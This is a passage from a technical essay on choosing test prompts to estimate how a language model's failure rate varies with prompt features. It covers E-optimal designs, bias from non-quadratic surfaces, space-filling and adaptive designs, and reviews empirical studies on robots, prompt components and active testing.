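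An evaluator wouldn't need either method for the cube. Dette and Grigoriev showed that the values −1, 0 and +1 are enough for a cube, so the 243 combinations of these values for five features include all the points an optimal design needs. The particle method is more useful when nobody knows where the support points should be, as in the logistic example. That model has only linear terms and assumes particular values for its coefficients. The new method's advantage there was less than 1%, and the table doesn't show how close 0.154 is to the optimum, which is unknown. The evaluator could find out by computing a certificate.

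### Regions described by inequalities

For a quadratic surface, the information matrix depends only on averages of products of up to four features, such as x₁² and x₁²x₂². These averages are called moments, and two features have 14 of them. The evaluator can choose the moments first and then work out the support points.

Not every set of numbers can be the moments of a design in the region. If the region is the set of points where g(x) ≥ 0 for some polynomial g, then the average over the design of g(x) times any squared polynomial can't be negative. Conditions of this kind can be written as constraints in a semidefinite programme.

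In the one-feature problem, for example, the interval from −1 to +1 is the set where 1 − x² ≥ 0. Multiplying by x² and averaging gives m₂ − m₄ ≥ 0, where m₂ and m₄ are the averages of x² and x⁴. For a symmetric design, raising m₄ never lowers λ, so the evaluator sets m₄ = m₂, and λ is then highest at m₂ = 2/5. The two averages are equal only if every prompt is at −1, 0 or +1, so m₂ = 2/5 requires a fifth of the prompts at each end. This is the familiar E-optimal design, and the method finds it without guessing the support points.

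In harder cases, some moments may satisfy a finite set of conditions even though no design has those moments. The programme then gives an upper bound on λ, which the evaluator can tighten by using higher-degree polynomials. *Approximate Optimal Designs for Multivariate Polynomial Regression* (De Castro, Gamboa and colleagues, 2017) develops this method for regions that need not be convex, and applies it to a polygon, a ring between two ellipses and a crescent. For a quadratic model on the polygon, the paper reports a D-optimal design with seven support points.

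All their examples are D-optimal designs. They extend the theory to E-optimality in two remarks, but their certificate of optimality uses a single eigenvector, which may not be enough when the smallest eigenvalue is repeated.

*Optimal designs for rational function regression* (2010) gives an exact solution for one feature when the region is made up of separate intervals. This would apply to logs in which every user's confidence score is either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10. The E-optimal design then puts about 204 prompts at each of 0 and 10 and 296 at each of 3 and 7. Its λ is 0.132, so having no scores between 3 and 7 has the same effect as losing about a third of the prompts.

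### Shares that add up to one

Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares of the user's turns spent repeating the claim, citing evidence and appealing to emotion. Because x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is always 1, the possible combinations form a triangle, or a higher-dimensional simplex if there are more features. In the ordinary quadratic model, the constant then duplicates the sum of the linear terms, so the information matrix is singular under every design.

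The usual remedy is Scheffé's model, which leaves out the constant and the squares:

θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + θ₁₂x₁x₂ + θ₁₃x₁x₃ + θ₂₃x₂x₃

It describes the same surfaces with six coefficients instead of ten. A natural list of candidates has the three corners, where the user has a single tactic, and the three edge midpoints, where the user divides the turns equally between two. The E-optimal design on this list puts 33/195 of the prompts at each corner and 32/195 at each midpoint, and λ is 1/195. The certificate is

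(8(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − 1)²/195

For a user who divides the turns equally among all three tactics, this is 2.8 times the bound, so the evaluator should add prompts with that combination. For example, putting 158 prompts at each corner, 125 at each midpoint and 151 in the centre raises λ by 24%, though this may not be the best allocation.

Much of the difference between an eigenvalue of 1/195 and one of 1/5 comes from how the terms are coded. A product such as x₁x₂ is never larger than 1/4, so an error of one percentage point in its coefficient changes the fitted failure rate by at most a quarter of a point. Multiplying each product by 4 would put all six terms on a scale from 0 to 1 and also change the E-optimal shares.

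*Constructing K-optimal designs for different Scheffé models* (2022) uses a related criterion, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A design can lower this ratio by reducing only the largest eigenvalue, which doesn't make the estimate of the worst-estimated combination more precise.

### A fixed number of prompt components

A similar constraint arises when prompts consist of reusable components, such as worked examples or instructions to check the answer. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, consider experiments where every prompt has the same number of components, because long prompts can make a model's reasoning worse. Each component is coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the codes always have the same sum and again duplicate the constant.

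Suppose there are seven components, A to G, and each prompt contains three. There are 35 possible prompts, but an evaluator can use just seven: ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, AEF, BFG and ACG. Each component appears in three of these prompts, and each pair appears together in exactly one.

If the model has one coefficient per component and no constant, this design is E-optimal. With three components per prompt, the eigenvalues of M add up to 3 under any design. The direction in which all seven coefficients are equal contributes 9/7 to this total, which leaves 12/7 for the six directions at right angles to it, an average of 2/7 each. The smallest eigenvalue therefore can't exceed 2/7, and the balanced design reaches 2/7 in all six directions.

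Perfect balance is often impossible with the available number of prompts, so Xie and colleagues make the counts as equal as they can. Their algorithm repeatedly replaces a component in a prompt with one that the prompt lacks, and keeps the change if it improves the balance. They prefer balance to the E-criterion because analysts usually screen the components first and then fit a smaller model with the ones that seem to matter, so a design has to work well for many different subsets of the components.

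### From shares to whole prompts

The particle method gives every point the same weight, so its result is an exact design if the number of particles equals the number of prompts. The other methods produce shares, which the evaluator has to round. *CVXSADes* (2024) recounts that statisticians have long disagreed about rounding, partly because it can remove points with small shares and so change the nature of the design.

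With ten prompts, the E-optimal design for two features assigns half a prompt to each corner of the square, one to each edge midpoint and four to the centre. Rounding the corners down to zero leaves no information about the interaction, so λ drops to 0. The rounding method that Pukelsheim and Rieder recommend gives every support point at least one prompt. Here it assigns one to each corner and midpoint and two to the centre, which gives a λ of 0.152 and an efficiency of 76%.

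A small budget doesn't always reduce efficiency much. For the pool with levels −1, 0 and 0.5, a design with ten prompts split 1, 5 and 4 across those levels is more than 99% efficient.

*Ascent with Quadratic Assistance for the Construction of Exact Experimental Designs* raises two further objections to rounding. Rounding can't add a support point that the original design lacks, even if the best exact design needs it. And when many designs are optimal, as on the cube with several features, it is unclear which one to round. The paper instead approximates the criterion by a quadratic function near the optimum and searches for whole numbers directly. *CVXSADes* also computes the optimal shares first, then uses a randomised algorithm to search for an exact design.

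The best exact E-optimal design may be impractical to find for a large pool, because the problem is NP-hard and no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives a fast algorithm that gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum if the number of prompts is at least of the order of p/ε². Halving ε quadruples the number of prompts that the guarantee requires. *Experimental Design Using Interlacing Polynomials* (2024) reports that this is the best possible rate for E-optimality, while p/ε is enough for D-optimality. It also reports that little is known about E-optimal designs with between p and 2p prompts, which is 21 to 42 for a quadratic in five features.

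Simple searches that add one prompt at a time can also stall on the E-criterion. *Optimal Spectral Design with Prior Information* (Kleywegt, Milz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coefficients that the existing data estimate equally well. One more observation can add information in only one direction, so the smallest eigenvalue stays the same wherever the experimenter places that observation. An evaluator can avoid this by adding prompts in groups, or by searching with one of the smooth criteria close to E-optimality.

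### Features from text embeddings

An evaluator might also take the features from a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a prompt's meaning. Such lists are far too long for a quadratic surface, which would have 296,065 coefficients with 768 numbers per prompt. The evaluator therefore has to reduce them to a few features first, for example by using the directions in which the prompts vary most.

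Even a few features can be nearly collinear, meaning that one is almost a linear function of the others. Suppose two features both run from −1 to +1 but never differ by more than 0.2 on any prompt in the pool. The difference between their slopes, scaled to unit length, gives the certificate (x₁ − x₂)²/2. This never exceeds 0.02 on the pool, so no choice of prompts can have a λ above 0.02. Even the best choice would need at least ten times as many prompts to match the E-optimal design for the full square.

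*Extensions of the regret-minimization algorithm for optimal design* (2025) presents a method for selecting points to make the sampled features as far from collinear as possible. The method solves a relaxed problem that allows fractional shares, then rounds the solution. This helps when the pool contains a few prompts that separate the features and that random sampling would mostly miss, but no selection method can help if the pool has no such prompts. Rescaling x₁ − x₂ to run from −1 to +1 would improve λ without making the separate slopes any easier to estimate.

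If the evaluator needs the separate slopes, they need new prompts. They cannot set an embedding feature directly, as they can the number of turns, but a language model can write many variants of each prompt. The evaluator can then embed all the variants and run only those for which the certificate exceeds its bound.

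## What goes wrong if the failure rate is not a quadratic function of the features?

All the designs so far are optimal for a failure rate that is exactly quadratic, in the features themselves or on the log-odds scale. Real failure rates are probably only roughly quadratic, and the fitted surface then has two kinds of error. Variance comes from the noise in a limited number of graded responses, and it shrinks as the evaluator runs more prompts. Bias is the gap between the true failure rate and the surface the evaluator would get on average if they repeated the test many times. Running more prompts at the same support points doesn't reduce it. At any combination of features,

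mean squared error = variance + bias²

The E-optimal design for two features has an average prediction variance of 4.0. If the noise variance is 0.09, as it is for a failure rate of 10%, the typical standard error with 1,000 prompts is 1.9 percentage points. Suppose the bias is typically 3 points.

| Prompts | Typical standard error | Total error with a bias of 3 points | How often a 95% interval contains the true rate |
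|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 65% |
| 4,000 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 12% |
| 16,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | almost never |

Bias and variance contribute equally at about 400 prompts. At 1,000, bias makes up 70% of the mean squared error, and running 15,000 more prompts lowers the total error only from 3.6 to 3.0 points. The confidence intervals also become misleading because they narrow around the wrong value.

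This weakens the case for optimal design when an evaluator can run many prompts. E-optimality reduces variance, and with 16,000 conversations there is little variance left to reduce. The evaluator would do better to use some of those conversations to find out the shape of the failure-rate surface.

### What three levels cannot show

The E-optimal design on the square uses only the values −1, 0 and +1 of each feature. At these values x³ equals x, so the data can't separate a cubic effect from a slope, however the prompts are divided among the three values. If the true failure rate contains the term 0.2x³, the fitted slope is 20 percentage points too high, and the fitted curve is wrong by up to 7.7 percentage points between these values.

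Narrow peaks or dips in the failure rate are worse, because the design can miss them entirely. Suppose the model fails 5% of the time, except when the user's confidence is between 7 and 8 out of 10, where it fails 40% of the time. In the −1-to-1 coding, this band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, a tenth of the range, and lies between two support points, so the E-optimal design puts no prompts in it. The evaluator would find a flat surface at 5%, with a typical standard error of 1.4 points, although the true average over the square is 8.5%. Even a million prompts at the same nine points would shrink the standard error without revealing the band.

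Uniform random sampling would put about 100 of 1,000 prompts in the band, and about 40 of those 100 would fail. A quadratic fitted to these data would still miss the band, because the fitted failure rate never rises above 12%. But the evaluator would find the band by counting failures by confidence score.

A lack-of-fit test is a more formal way to check whether the observed failure rates at the support points differ from the fitted ones by more than noise would explain. With one feature, the E-optimal design makes this test impossible, because the fitted curve passes exactly through the three observed rates. *Optimal designs which are efficient for lack of fit tests* calls this problem even more serious than the difference between optimal designs and the designs that practitioners accept.

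With two features, nine support points and six coefficients leave three degrees of freedom for testing whether the quadratic fits. The test can detect, for example, that the effect of confidence curves more in long conversations than in short ones, but it can't detect a cubic effect of confidence or the narrow band, because a quadratic can match either one exactly at the three levels.

### The argument for spreading prompts out

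Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, made the classic case for accounting for bias when choosing a design. In their simplest example, an experimenter fits a straight line over the range from −1 to +1 when the true function is quadratic. They measured a design's spread by the root-mean-square distance of its points from the centre.

If only variance matters, this distance should be as large as possible. If only bias matters, it should be 0.58, the same as for points spread evenly over the range. The best compromise is closer to 0.58 than Box and Draper expected. It is 0.62 when variance and bias contribute equally, and only 0.72 when variance contributes four times as much as bias. Box and Draper concluded that an experimenter who has to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore variance.

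The contrast is partly due to their setting, where the experimenter can take observations far outside the range of interest. An evaluator whose confidence scale ends at −1 and +1 can't spread prompts without limit. But the contrast also appears when a quadratic is fitted on a limited range. Box and Draper proved that, when the true function is a polynomial of higher degree than the fitted one, the average squared bias is smallest if the design's moments, up to the sum of the two degrees, match those of a uniform distribution over the range. For a quadratic fitted to a cubic, this means that x² should average 1/3 and x⁴ should average 1/5. In the E-optimal design, both average 2/5.

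With a cubic coefficient of 20 points, the typical bias is 5.5 points under the E-optimal design and 3.0 under an even spread. With 1,000 prompts, the even spread has a slightly larger standard error (1.6 points instead of 1.4), but its total error is smaller whenever the cubic coefficient exceeds 3.6 points. With 10,000 prompts, that threshold falls to 1.1 points, and few evaluators could rule out cubic effects this small.

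However, the theorem doesn't strictly require an even spread. Putting 278 prompts at −0.77, 444 at 0 and 278 at +0.77 matches all the moments needed to guard against a cubic, and it has the same bias and variance as the even spread. But with only three levels, it allows no test of fit and misses the narrow band. Box and Draper recommended even spacing only for an experimenter who knows nothing about the function, since most functions are smooth enough for the lower-order terms to matter most.

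In 1975, Peter Huber dropped the assumption that the true function is a polynomial. He allowed any departure from the model whose average square stays below a limit, and looked for the design with the smallest worst-case error. If the fitted model is a straight line and bias and variance get equal weight, prompts should be about four times as dense at the ends of the range as in the middle. Giving bias more weight spreads the prompts more evenly, and giving variance more weight moves them towards the ends.

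*Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (Wiens, 2025) shows that such designs also minimise the variance while keeping the worst-case bias below a chosen limit, a goal that may be easier to explain to an evaluator. The solutions range from the I-optimal design to the even spread. For a straight line and 40 possible levels, moving from the I-optimal design to the even spread raises the average variance by 48% but cuts the worst-case squared bias by a factor of 20.

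Spreading the design points over part of the range can greatly reduce bias while adding little variance. *Jittering and Clustering* (Wiens, 2023) starts from the I-optimal design for a quadratic, with support points at −1, 0 and +1, and replaces them with three clusters of points that together cover half of the range. Compared with clusters that cover only 4% of the range, these raise the variance by 9% and lower the worst-case squared bias from 213 to 2.6.

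Even so, the wider clusters cover confidence scores from 0 to 1.25, 3.75 to 6.25 and 8.75 to 10, so they would miss the band between 7 and 8. A limit on the average error over the whole range does not guarantee that the evaluator will notice a large error in a small part of it.

The case for spreading prompts out also depends on which departures from the quadratic model the evaluator is worried about. *Robustness of Design* (Wiens, 2015) describes work by several statisticians who limited the departure at each point instead of on average. The resulting designs often concentrate on a few extreme points, much like designs that ignore bias. Wiens objects that such designs aren't really robust because they leave the interior unexplored. His objection seems right for an evaluator who worries about unexpected failures.

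The evaluator can also choose what "evenly" means. If the evaluator wants the quadratic that fits best on average over users' real conversations, sampling at random from those conversations removes the bias in its coefficients. This is a better argument for random sampling from logs than the fact that such sampling is E-optimal in a specially chosen coding of the features.

The evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give to bias. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, recommend choosing this weight by judgement. They also find that designs derived for independent outcomes remain minimax over a broad class of correlated outcomes, including those that are all equally correlated.

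### Keeping most of the design

An evaluator can still keep the precision of a designed allocation. The table compares several ways of dealing with the cubic effect of 20 points, using one feature, 1,000 prompts and a noise variance of 0.09. All errors are in percentage points.

| Model and placement | Typical standard error | Typical bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, E-optimal | 1.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
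| Quadratic, even spread | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Cubic, even spread | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Cubic, E-optimal | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Separate quadratics for each half, both E-optimal | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Adding a cubic term works best here because the true failure rate is a cubic function. The E-optimal design for that model puts 127 prompts at each end and 373 at each of −0.5 and +0.5. If the cubic term turns out to be unnecessary, including it raises the standard error from 1.4 points to 1.7. The number of extra coefficients grows quickly with more features. A full cubic in five features has 56 coefficients, compared with 21 for the quadratic. A cubic would also still smooth over the narrow band.

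The evaluator can also keep the quadratic but add check points. If 200 of the 1,000 prompts move from the E-optimal design to −0.5 and +0.5, the E-efficiency falls to 84%, but a test for a cubic term now detects the 20-point effect about 91% of the time. *Optimal designs which are efficient for lack of fit tests* develops this idea for polynomials. Some of the points give the test good power, and the rest are chosen to make the whole design optimal for estimating the coefficient of interest if the test detects no lack of fit.

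*MOODE* (2024) presents an R package that searches for designs balancing precise estimates, detection of lack of fit, and robustness to omitted terms. In a case study with three features and 36 runs, compromise designs scored well on all three.

A design can rely too heavily on check points. Box and Draper found that, for a fixed spread, the design that best reveals curvature in a supposedly straight line puts all but two of the observations in the centre and one far out on each side. They rejected it because it would perform badly if the truth contained anything other than a quadratic term. For departures of unknown shape, Wiens reports in the 2015 chapter that spacing the observations evenly maximises the test's lowest power over all departures above a given size.

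An evaluator could therefore mix the two approaches. With two features, placing 800 prompts E-optimally and spreading the other 200 evenly over the square still gives an E-efficiency of 89%. Each tenth of the confidence scale gets 20 of the spread-out prompts, and the evaluator can flag any tenth in which at least five of them fail. This would catch the band between 7 and 8 about 95% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in fewer than 3% of evaluations if the failure rate were 5% everywhere. It would work less well for a band that straddles two tenths. Check points at −0.5 and +0.5 would also catch the band between 7 and 8, but only because +0.5 happens to lie inside it.

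The evaluator can also fit a separate quadratic in each region of the feature space. Halving the range of a feature divides the cubic effect within each half by eight, which removes most of the bias, while the variance only doubles because each half gets half the prompts. Splitting five features at once would produce 32 regions, so it makes sense to split only where check points or a test of fit show a problem. *Robustness of Design* describes a related method by Sinha and Wiens. After each batch, the method estimates the departure from the model by smoothing the residuals, then places the next batch where it should reduce the total error most.

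### Space-filling designs and Gaussian processes

Evaluators who doubt that any polynomial describes the failure rate well can use a space-filling design, which places prompts so that no part of the feature region is far from one of them. They then need a more flexible method than polynomial regression to estimate the failure rate from the outcomes.

A common choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown surface as a random function whose values at two points are more strongly correlated the closer the points are. The prediction at a new point is a weighted combination of the observed outcomes, usually with the most weight on nearby ones, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the tested prompts. The evaluator can calculate this uncertainty, like the information matrix, before running any prompts, provided they have fixed the correlations and the noise level.

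More flexible models give less precise estimates. The crudest divides the confidence scale into tenths and estimates a separate failure rate for each. With 1,000 prompts spread evenly and a failure rate of 10%, each estimate has a standard error of 3.0 points, about twice that of the quadratic. A Gaussian process can reduce this error by using information from neighbouring prompts, but the evaluator has to choose, or estimate from the data, the distance over which to do so. If that distance is much greater than the width of the band, the fitted surface will smooth the band away, as the quadratic does.

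Space-filling designs also work poorly when there are many features. Suppose a model fails only in a region that covers a tenth of each feature's range. With two features, about ten of 1,000 uniformly random prompts fall in it. The chance that none do is 37% with three features and 99% with five. Designs for a quadratic wouldn't find such a region either, but they can estimate broad trends in five features from 1,000 prompts.

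How the evaluator should use a Gaussian process depends on the goal. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) distinguishes between approximating a whole surface, locating the boundary of the region where a system fails, and estimating the overall probability of failure. Prompts that serve one goal may be of little use for another. For example, prompts chosen to approximate the whole surface may mostly lie where the system works, and so provide little information about how often it fails.

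Renganathan and Booth's method estimates the overall probability of failure. It samples more often where the Gaussian process predicts failures and weights each outcome to correct for this. A point that is ten times as likely to appear in the test as in normal use counts for a tenth as much. Some samples always come from the normal-use distribution, because a search guided only by predictions could miss an isolated failure region that the initial samples didn't reach. The guarantee holds in the limit of many samples, so a limited test can still miss a small region. They study systems that give the same result every time, whereas an evaluator of language models would have to allow for prompts that fail only some of the time.

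### Searching for separate failures

Sometimes the evaluator wants a varied list of failures to fix and doesn't need to map the failure rate. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, tested on self-driving and robot tasks. The method combines a limited number of expensive tests with many results from a cheaper stand-in, such as a simulator. In each round, it selects candidate scenarios from poorly explored regions, keeps those with a high predicted risk of failure, groups them into clusters and tests one from each.

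An experiment on a system that detects vehicles in road scenes shows why exploration matters. Coverage measures how far apart the discovered failures are.

| Version of the method | Share of tests that found a failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 11% | 0.91 |
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| No exploration | 30% | 0.60 |
| No exploration or clustering | 32% | 0.48 |

In the vehicle task, the version without exploration or clustering found the most failures, but they were the most alike, so a developer who only counted failures would choose the wrong version. In a robot grasping task, a version without the exploration step concentrated on one narrow failure region and did no better than random sampling.

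To use this approach for prompts, an evaluator needs a distance measure under which the model tends to fail on nearby prompts for similar reasons. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on such a measure. Text embeddings might provide one, but two prompts about the same disease can be close in meaning and still differ in whatever makes the model fail.

Such a search looks for failures on purpose, so its failure rate is not an estimate of the failure rate in deployment. Even within a newly found region, the first few results will tend to overstate the region's failure rate, because the evaluator singled out the region on the basis of those results. The evaluator can correct this by running a fresh sample of prompts there and fitting a separate surface to the new outcomes.

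## Has choosing prompts by design beaten random sampling in tests on AI systems?

No known study directly tests E-optimal prompt allocation. Such a test would choose one set of prompts E-optimally and another at random, fit the same failure-rate model to each, and compare the errors. The closest studies estimate other things, such as a robot's score in different settings, the effects of prompt components, or one overall rate. Their results are more relevant to E-optimality the closer their problem is to estimating how a failure rate varies with prompt features.

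Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan (2025) use a similar set-up in *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering*. They describe prompts by features, fit a Bayesian regression to the results and choose each new prompt to make the most of a limited evaluation budget. But they are looking for the best prompt, so they have little reason to test prompts that work badly, which are the most useful ones for estimating how the failure rate varies with prompt features.

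### Mapping where a robot fails

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) estimated a surface over features in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. They tested a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and instructions. The three tasks were picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. The features were the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table height (three levels) and the camera position (three views).

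The researchers first ran the robot once in every setting that the arm could reach, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each. They then used the recorded scores to simulate tests of 100 trials. For random testing, they chose all 100 settings at random. For adaptive testing, they chose the first 30 at random, then repeatedly fitted a statistical model to the scores so far and used it to pick the next setting. They tried several models, including Gaussian processes and groups of neural networks, and several rules for picking. One rule picks the setting with the most uncertain prediction, and another picks the setting that would most reduce the average uncertainty over all settings, which is I-optimality applied one trial at a time. No rule was based on the worst-estimated combination of coefficients.

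Adaptive testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 to match random testing's lowest error, measured as the root-mean-square difference between predicted and recorded scores. On a measure that also accounts for how realistic the uncertainty estimates are, it needed 50 to 65 fewer. Its results also varied less from one replay to the next, which matters to an evaluator who can run the test only once. However, Liao and colleagues call random testing a strong baseline, and not every adaptive variant beat it.

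The saving in trials may sound larger than it is, because every method's error levelled off above zero, and on a nearly flat curve a small difference in error corresponds to many trials. The random arm also always used a Gaussian process, while the best adaptive variant used neural networks, so the difference between them could reflect the choice of model as well as the choice of trials.

The more important difference between the robot and language models is noise. The robot's scores were graded in half-point steps up to 2, 3 or 6, and it behaved so consistently that the researchers treated its randomness as negligible. Repeating a test at the same setting then adds almost no information, so a good design spreads tests across different settings. When outcomes are pass-or-fail and noisy, running many prompts at one support point is worthwhile. The robot's scores also showed little of the interaction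 that corner points measure, since the effects of an unfamiliar camera view and an unfamiliar table height were roughly additive.

The study is decent evidence that choosing test settings can improve a map over a few features. It doesn't show that a fixed quadratic design would do the same, and a quadratic in camera view would make no sense because the three views have no natural order.

Liao and colleagues also tried using the map to improve the robot. On the cup task, they retrained it on new demonstrations, either at settings where it had failed in testing or at the same number of settings where the model confidently predicted failure. Retraining on the observed failures raised the average score (out of 3) by 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the predicted failures. A developer who mainly wants to fix a system may therefore gain less from a map than its accuracy suggests.

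### Which parts of a prompt matter?

Two experiments on language models estimated the effects of prompt components. Xie and colleagues tested 15 components, three per prompt. The components included "Think through this step by step" and instructions to set up equations and to organise the information in a table. When every prompt has the same number of components, as here, the researchers' designs balance how often the components appear. Each design used 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 school mathematics problems with each prompt, so each design required 4,200 calls.

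They tuned three balanced designs, each for a different guess at how many components matter. As a check, they took the three components that looked most helpful under each design and tested them together on new problems. The table compares these designs with a random one. A component counts as confirmed if two different statistical analyses both identified it.

| Design | Largest standard error divided by smallest | Components confirmed | Gain in accuracy on new problems (points) |
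|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, tuned for 3 components | 1.26 | 3 | zero or less |
| Balanced, tuned for 4 | 1.16 | 4 | 1.1 ± 1.3 |
| Balanced, tuned for 5 | 1.37 | 0 | 1.8 ± 1.6 |
| Random | 2.87 | 1 | 1.1 ± 1.3 |

As the theory predicts, balancing the design made the coefficients about equally precise. (According to the paper's text, each tuned design had three or four confirmed components, but the table shows none for the third design.) On new problems, though, the random design did about as well as the balanced ones, and none of the gains is clearly different from zero. Xie and colleagues attribute the random design's performance to chance. They may be right, but chance could also explain the result of the balanced design that did best on new problems, since it had no confirmed components.

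Harmful components were much easier to find than helpful ones. The instructions to use equations and tables both lowered accuracy, and eight of the nine designs in the full comparison each identified three components that together lowered accuracy on new problems by between 4.2 and 7.1 points. The three identified by the random design lowered it by 6.7 points. The model already solved about 83% of problems without any of the components, so accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise.

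A random design is most likely to be lopsided when there are few prompts per coefficient, and this experiment had 21 prompts for 15 coefficients. With 1,000 prompts, a random choice would include each component about equally often, so balance alone probably wouldn't help an evaluator with a large budget much. The balanced designs also relied on a pilot of 800 extra calls to tune them, which the random design didn't need.

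Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, come closest to testing E-optimality. They asked DeepSeek to prove a standard result in statistics and varied four features of the prompt: whether it described the model's role before or after the problem, whether it included formulas, whether it was long or short, and whether it described the role precisely or vaguely. They were interested in the first two features. In each of eight batches, they collected one response to each of the 16 combinations. They scored the responses with a fixed rubric that gave up to six points for the proof, minus one point per 1,000 tokens.

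The experiment was meant to stop early if the two features of interest had too little effect to matter. After each batch, a test updated a running measure of evidence called an e-value. The experiment stopped once the e-value passed 20, a threshold that keeps the chance of stopping wrongly below 5%. The balanced design stopped after four batches, while a random design and two adaptive ones used all eight without reaching a conclusion.

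The balanced design is E-optimal for the effects of interest, but it is also optimal on D-optimality and every other common criterion, so the result is not evidence that E-optimality is better than the other criteria. The result also comes from a single run, in which the e-value reached about 23, not far above the threshold. The random arm used a different test, which removed the effects of the other features separately in each batch. With six such effects and 16 responses per batch, that alone would lose more than a third of the information, while a single regression on all 128 responses would lose only about 5%.

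Simulations in the same paper are more informative about placement. The random design drew the two features of interest uniformly between −1 and +1, while the balanced design used only the two ends. The random design's squared error in the coefficients was 3.2 times as large. A uniform feature has a mean square of 1/3, compared with 1 at the ends, so in theory the narrower spread alone would make the error 3 times as large. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from using the ends of the scale rather than from exact balance.

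This carries over to the slopes of a failure-rate surface, provided the evaluator can write prompts at the extremes, but not to its curvature.

Yu and colleagues also tested an adaptive design that concentrated on the direction in which the effects seemed to lie. Its squared error was about 2.5 times that of the balanced design. They prove that, in the limiting case they study, no adaptive scheme can improve on spreading the information equally over all directions when the direction of the effects is unknown and the noise is constant. This is the reasoning behind E-optimality. With pass-or-fail outcomes, the noise depends on the failure rate, so adapting to early results can still help.

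### Estimating one overall rate

Most of the evidence on language models concerns a single number, such as a model's accuracy on a benchmark or its failure rate over a known mix of users. The classical method for this is Neyman allocation. The evaluator divides the prompts into groups and samples each group separately. If group h makes up a share Wₕ of the mix and its outcomes have standard deviation σₕ, then nₕ prompts from each group give an overall rate with variance

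W₁²σ₁²/n₁ + W₂²σ₂²/n₂ + …

Adding one prompt to group h lowers the variance of the estimate by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². For a fixed total number of prompts, the variance is lowest when this reduction is the same in every group, so nₕ should be proportional to Wₕσₕ. This gives more prompts to larger and noisier groups.

In the earlier example, the failure rate is 1% for hesitant users, 5% for moderately confident users and 30% for users who are certain. If each kind makes up a third of users, the overall rate is 12%. The table gives the standard error of an estimate of this overall rate from 1,000 prompts.

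| Allocation | Prompts per group | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of users | about 333 each, by chance | 1.03 |
| Proportional to group size | 333, 333, 334 | 0.94 |
| Neyman | 128, 281, 591 | 0.82 |

A random sample would need about 1,580 prompts to match the Neyman allocation. The Neyman allocation has an E-efficiency of 79% for fitting a quadratic through the three rates, but only 34% for a quadratic in the log-odds, because it assigns few prompts to the users who rarely see a failure. An evaluator can therefore use one allocation to estimate both the overall failure rate and how it varies only if they care about absolute errors rather than rare failures.

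Neyman allocation needs the standard deviations, which depend on the unknown failure rates. Estimating them from a small pilot can go badly wrong when failures are rare. With 20 pilot prompts per group, the chance of seeing no failures is 82% in the 1% group and 36% in the 5% group. When that happens, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the rule allocates no more prompts to that group, and its estimated failure rate stays at 0%. Overestimating the standard deviation is much less harmful. If one of the 20 prompts fails in the 1% group, that group just gets too many prompts.

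Adding half a failure and half a pass to each group's pilot results prevents the estimate of zero. Another fix is to add a constant to every estimated standard deviation. With a constant of 0.75, the allocation based on the true rates would be 281, 320 and 399 prompts, and the standard error would be 0.89 points. That keeps about two thirds of the reduction in variance. No group can be left with almost no prompts, because the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail outcome is at most 0.5.

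### Letting another model choose the questions

Active testing gets its guesses from a second model, called a surrogate, instead of a pilot. The surrogate predicts how badly the model under test will do on each question in a pool. The evaluator samples questions with a high predicted loss more often and obtains correct answers only for the sampled questions. The evaluator then gives each result less weight the more likely its question was to be chosen, which keeps the estimate of the average loss unbiased even if the surrogate is poor.

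Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tried active testing on Llama 2 models and four text-classification datasets. The surrogate model was given a few labelled examples in its prompt, needed no further training, and could be ten times smaller than the model under test. The median reduction in squared error compared with random sampling was 32% across datasets, models and budgets of up to 400 labels. Random sampling would need nearly 50% more labels to reduce its error by as much.

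In one case, active testing did poorly because the dataset contained wrong labels. A 70-billion-parameter surrogate kept choosing sentences on which the tested model seemed badly wrong, but 75% of the 45 worst cases were mislabeled. Removing such cases solved the problem. An imperfect grader is likely to cause the same problem, since a method that looks for surprising failures will also find correct answers that the grader marked as failures.

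The gain doesn't seem to extend to tasks where models write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the same weighting method to such tasks, and it didn't beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, because a failure gets a very large weight when the surrogate wrongly predicts that the question will be easy, and a few such failures dominate the estimate.

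Their own method again uses groups. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the evaluator sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. The evaluator then uses the small model's agreement with itself to roughly estimate each group's standard deviation for the Neyman formula. The formula includes the constant of 0.75 described above, so no group gets more than 5/3 as many labels as another of the same size.

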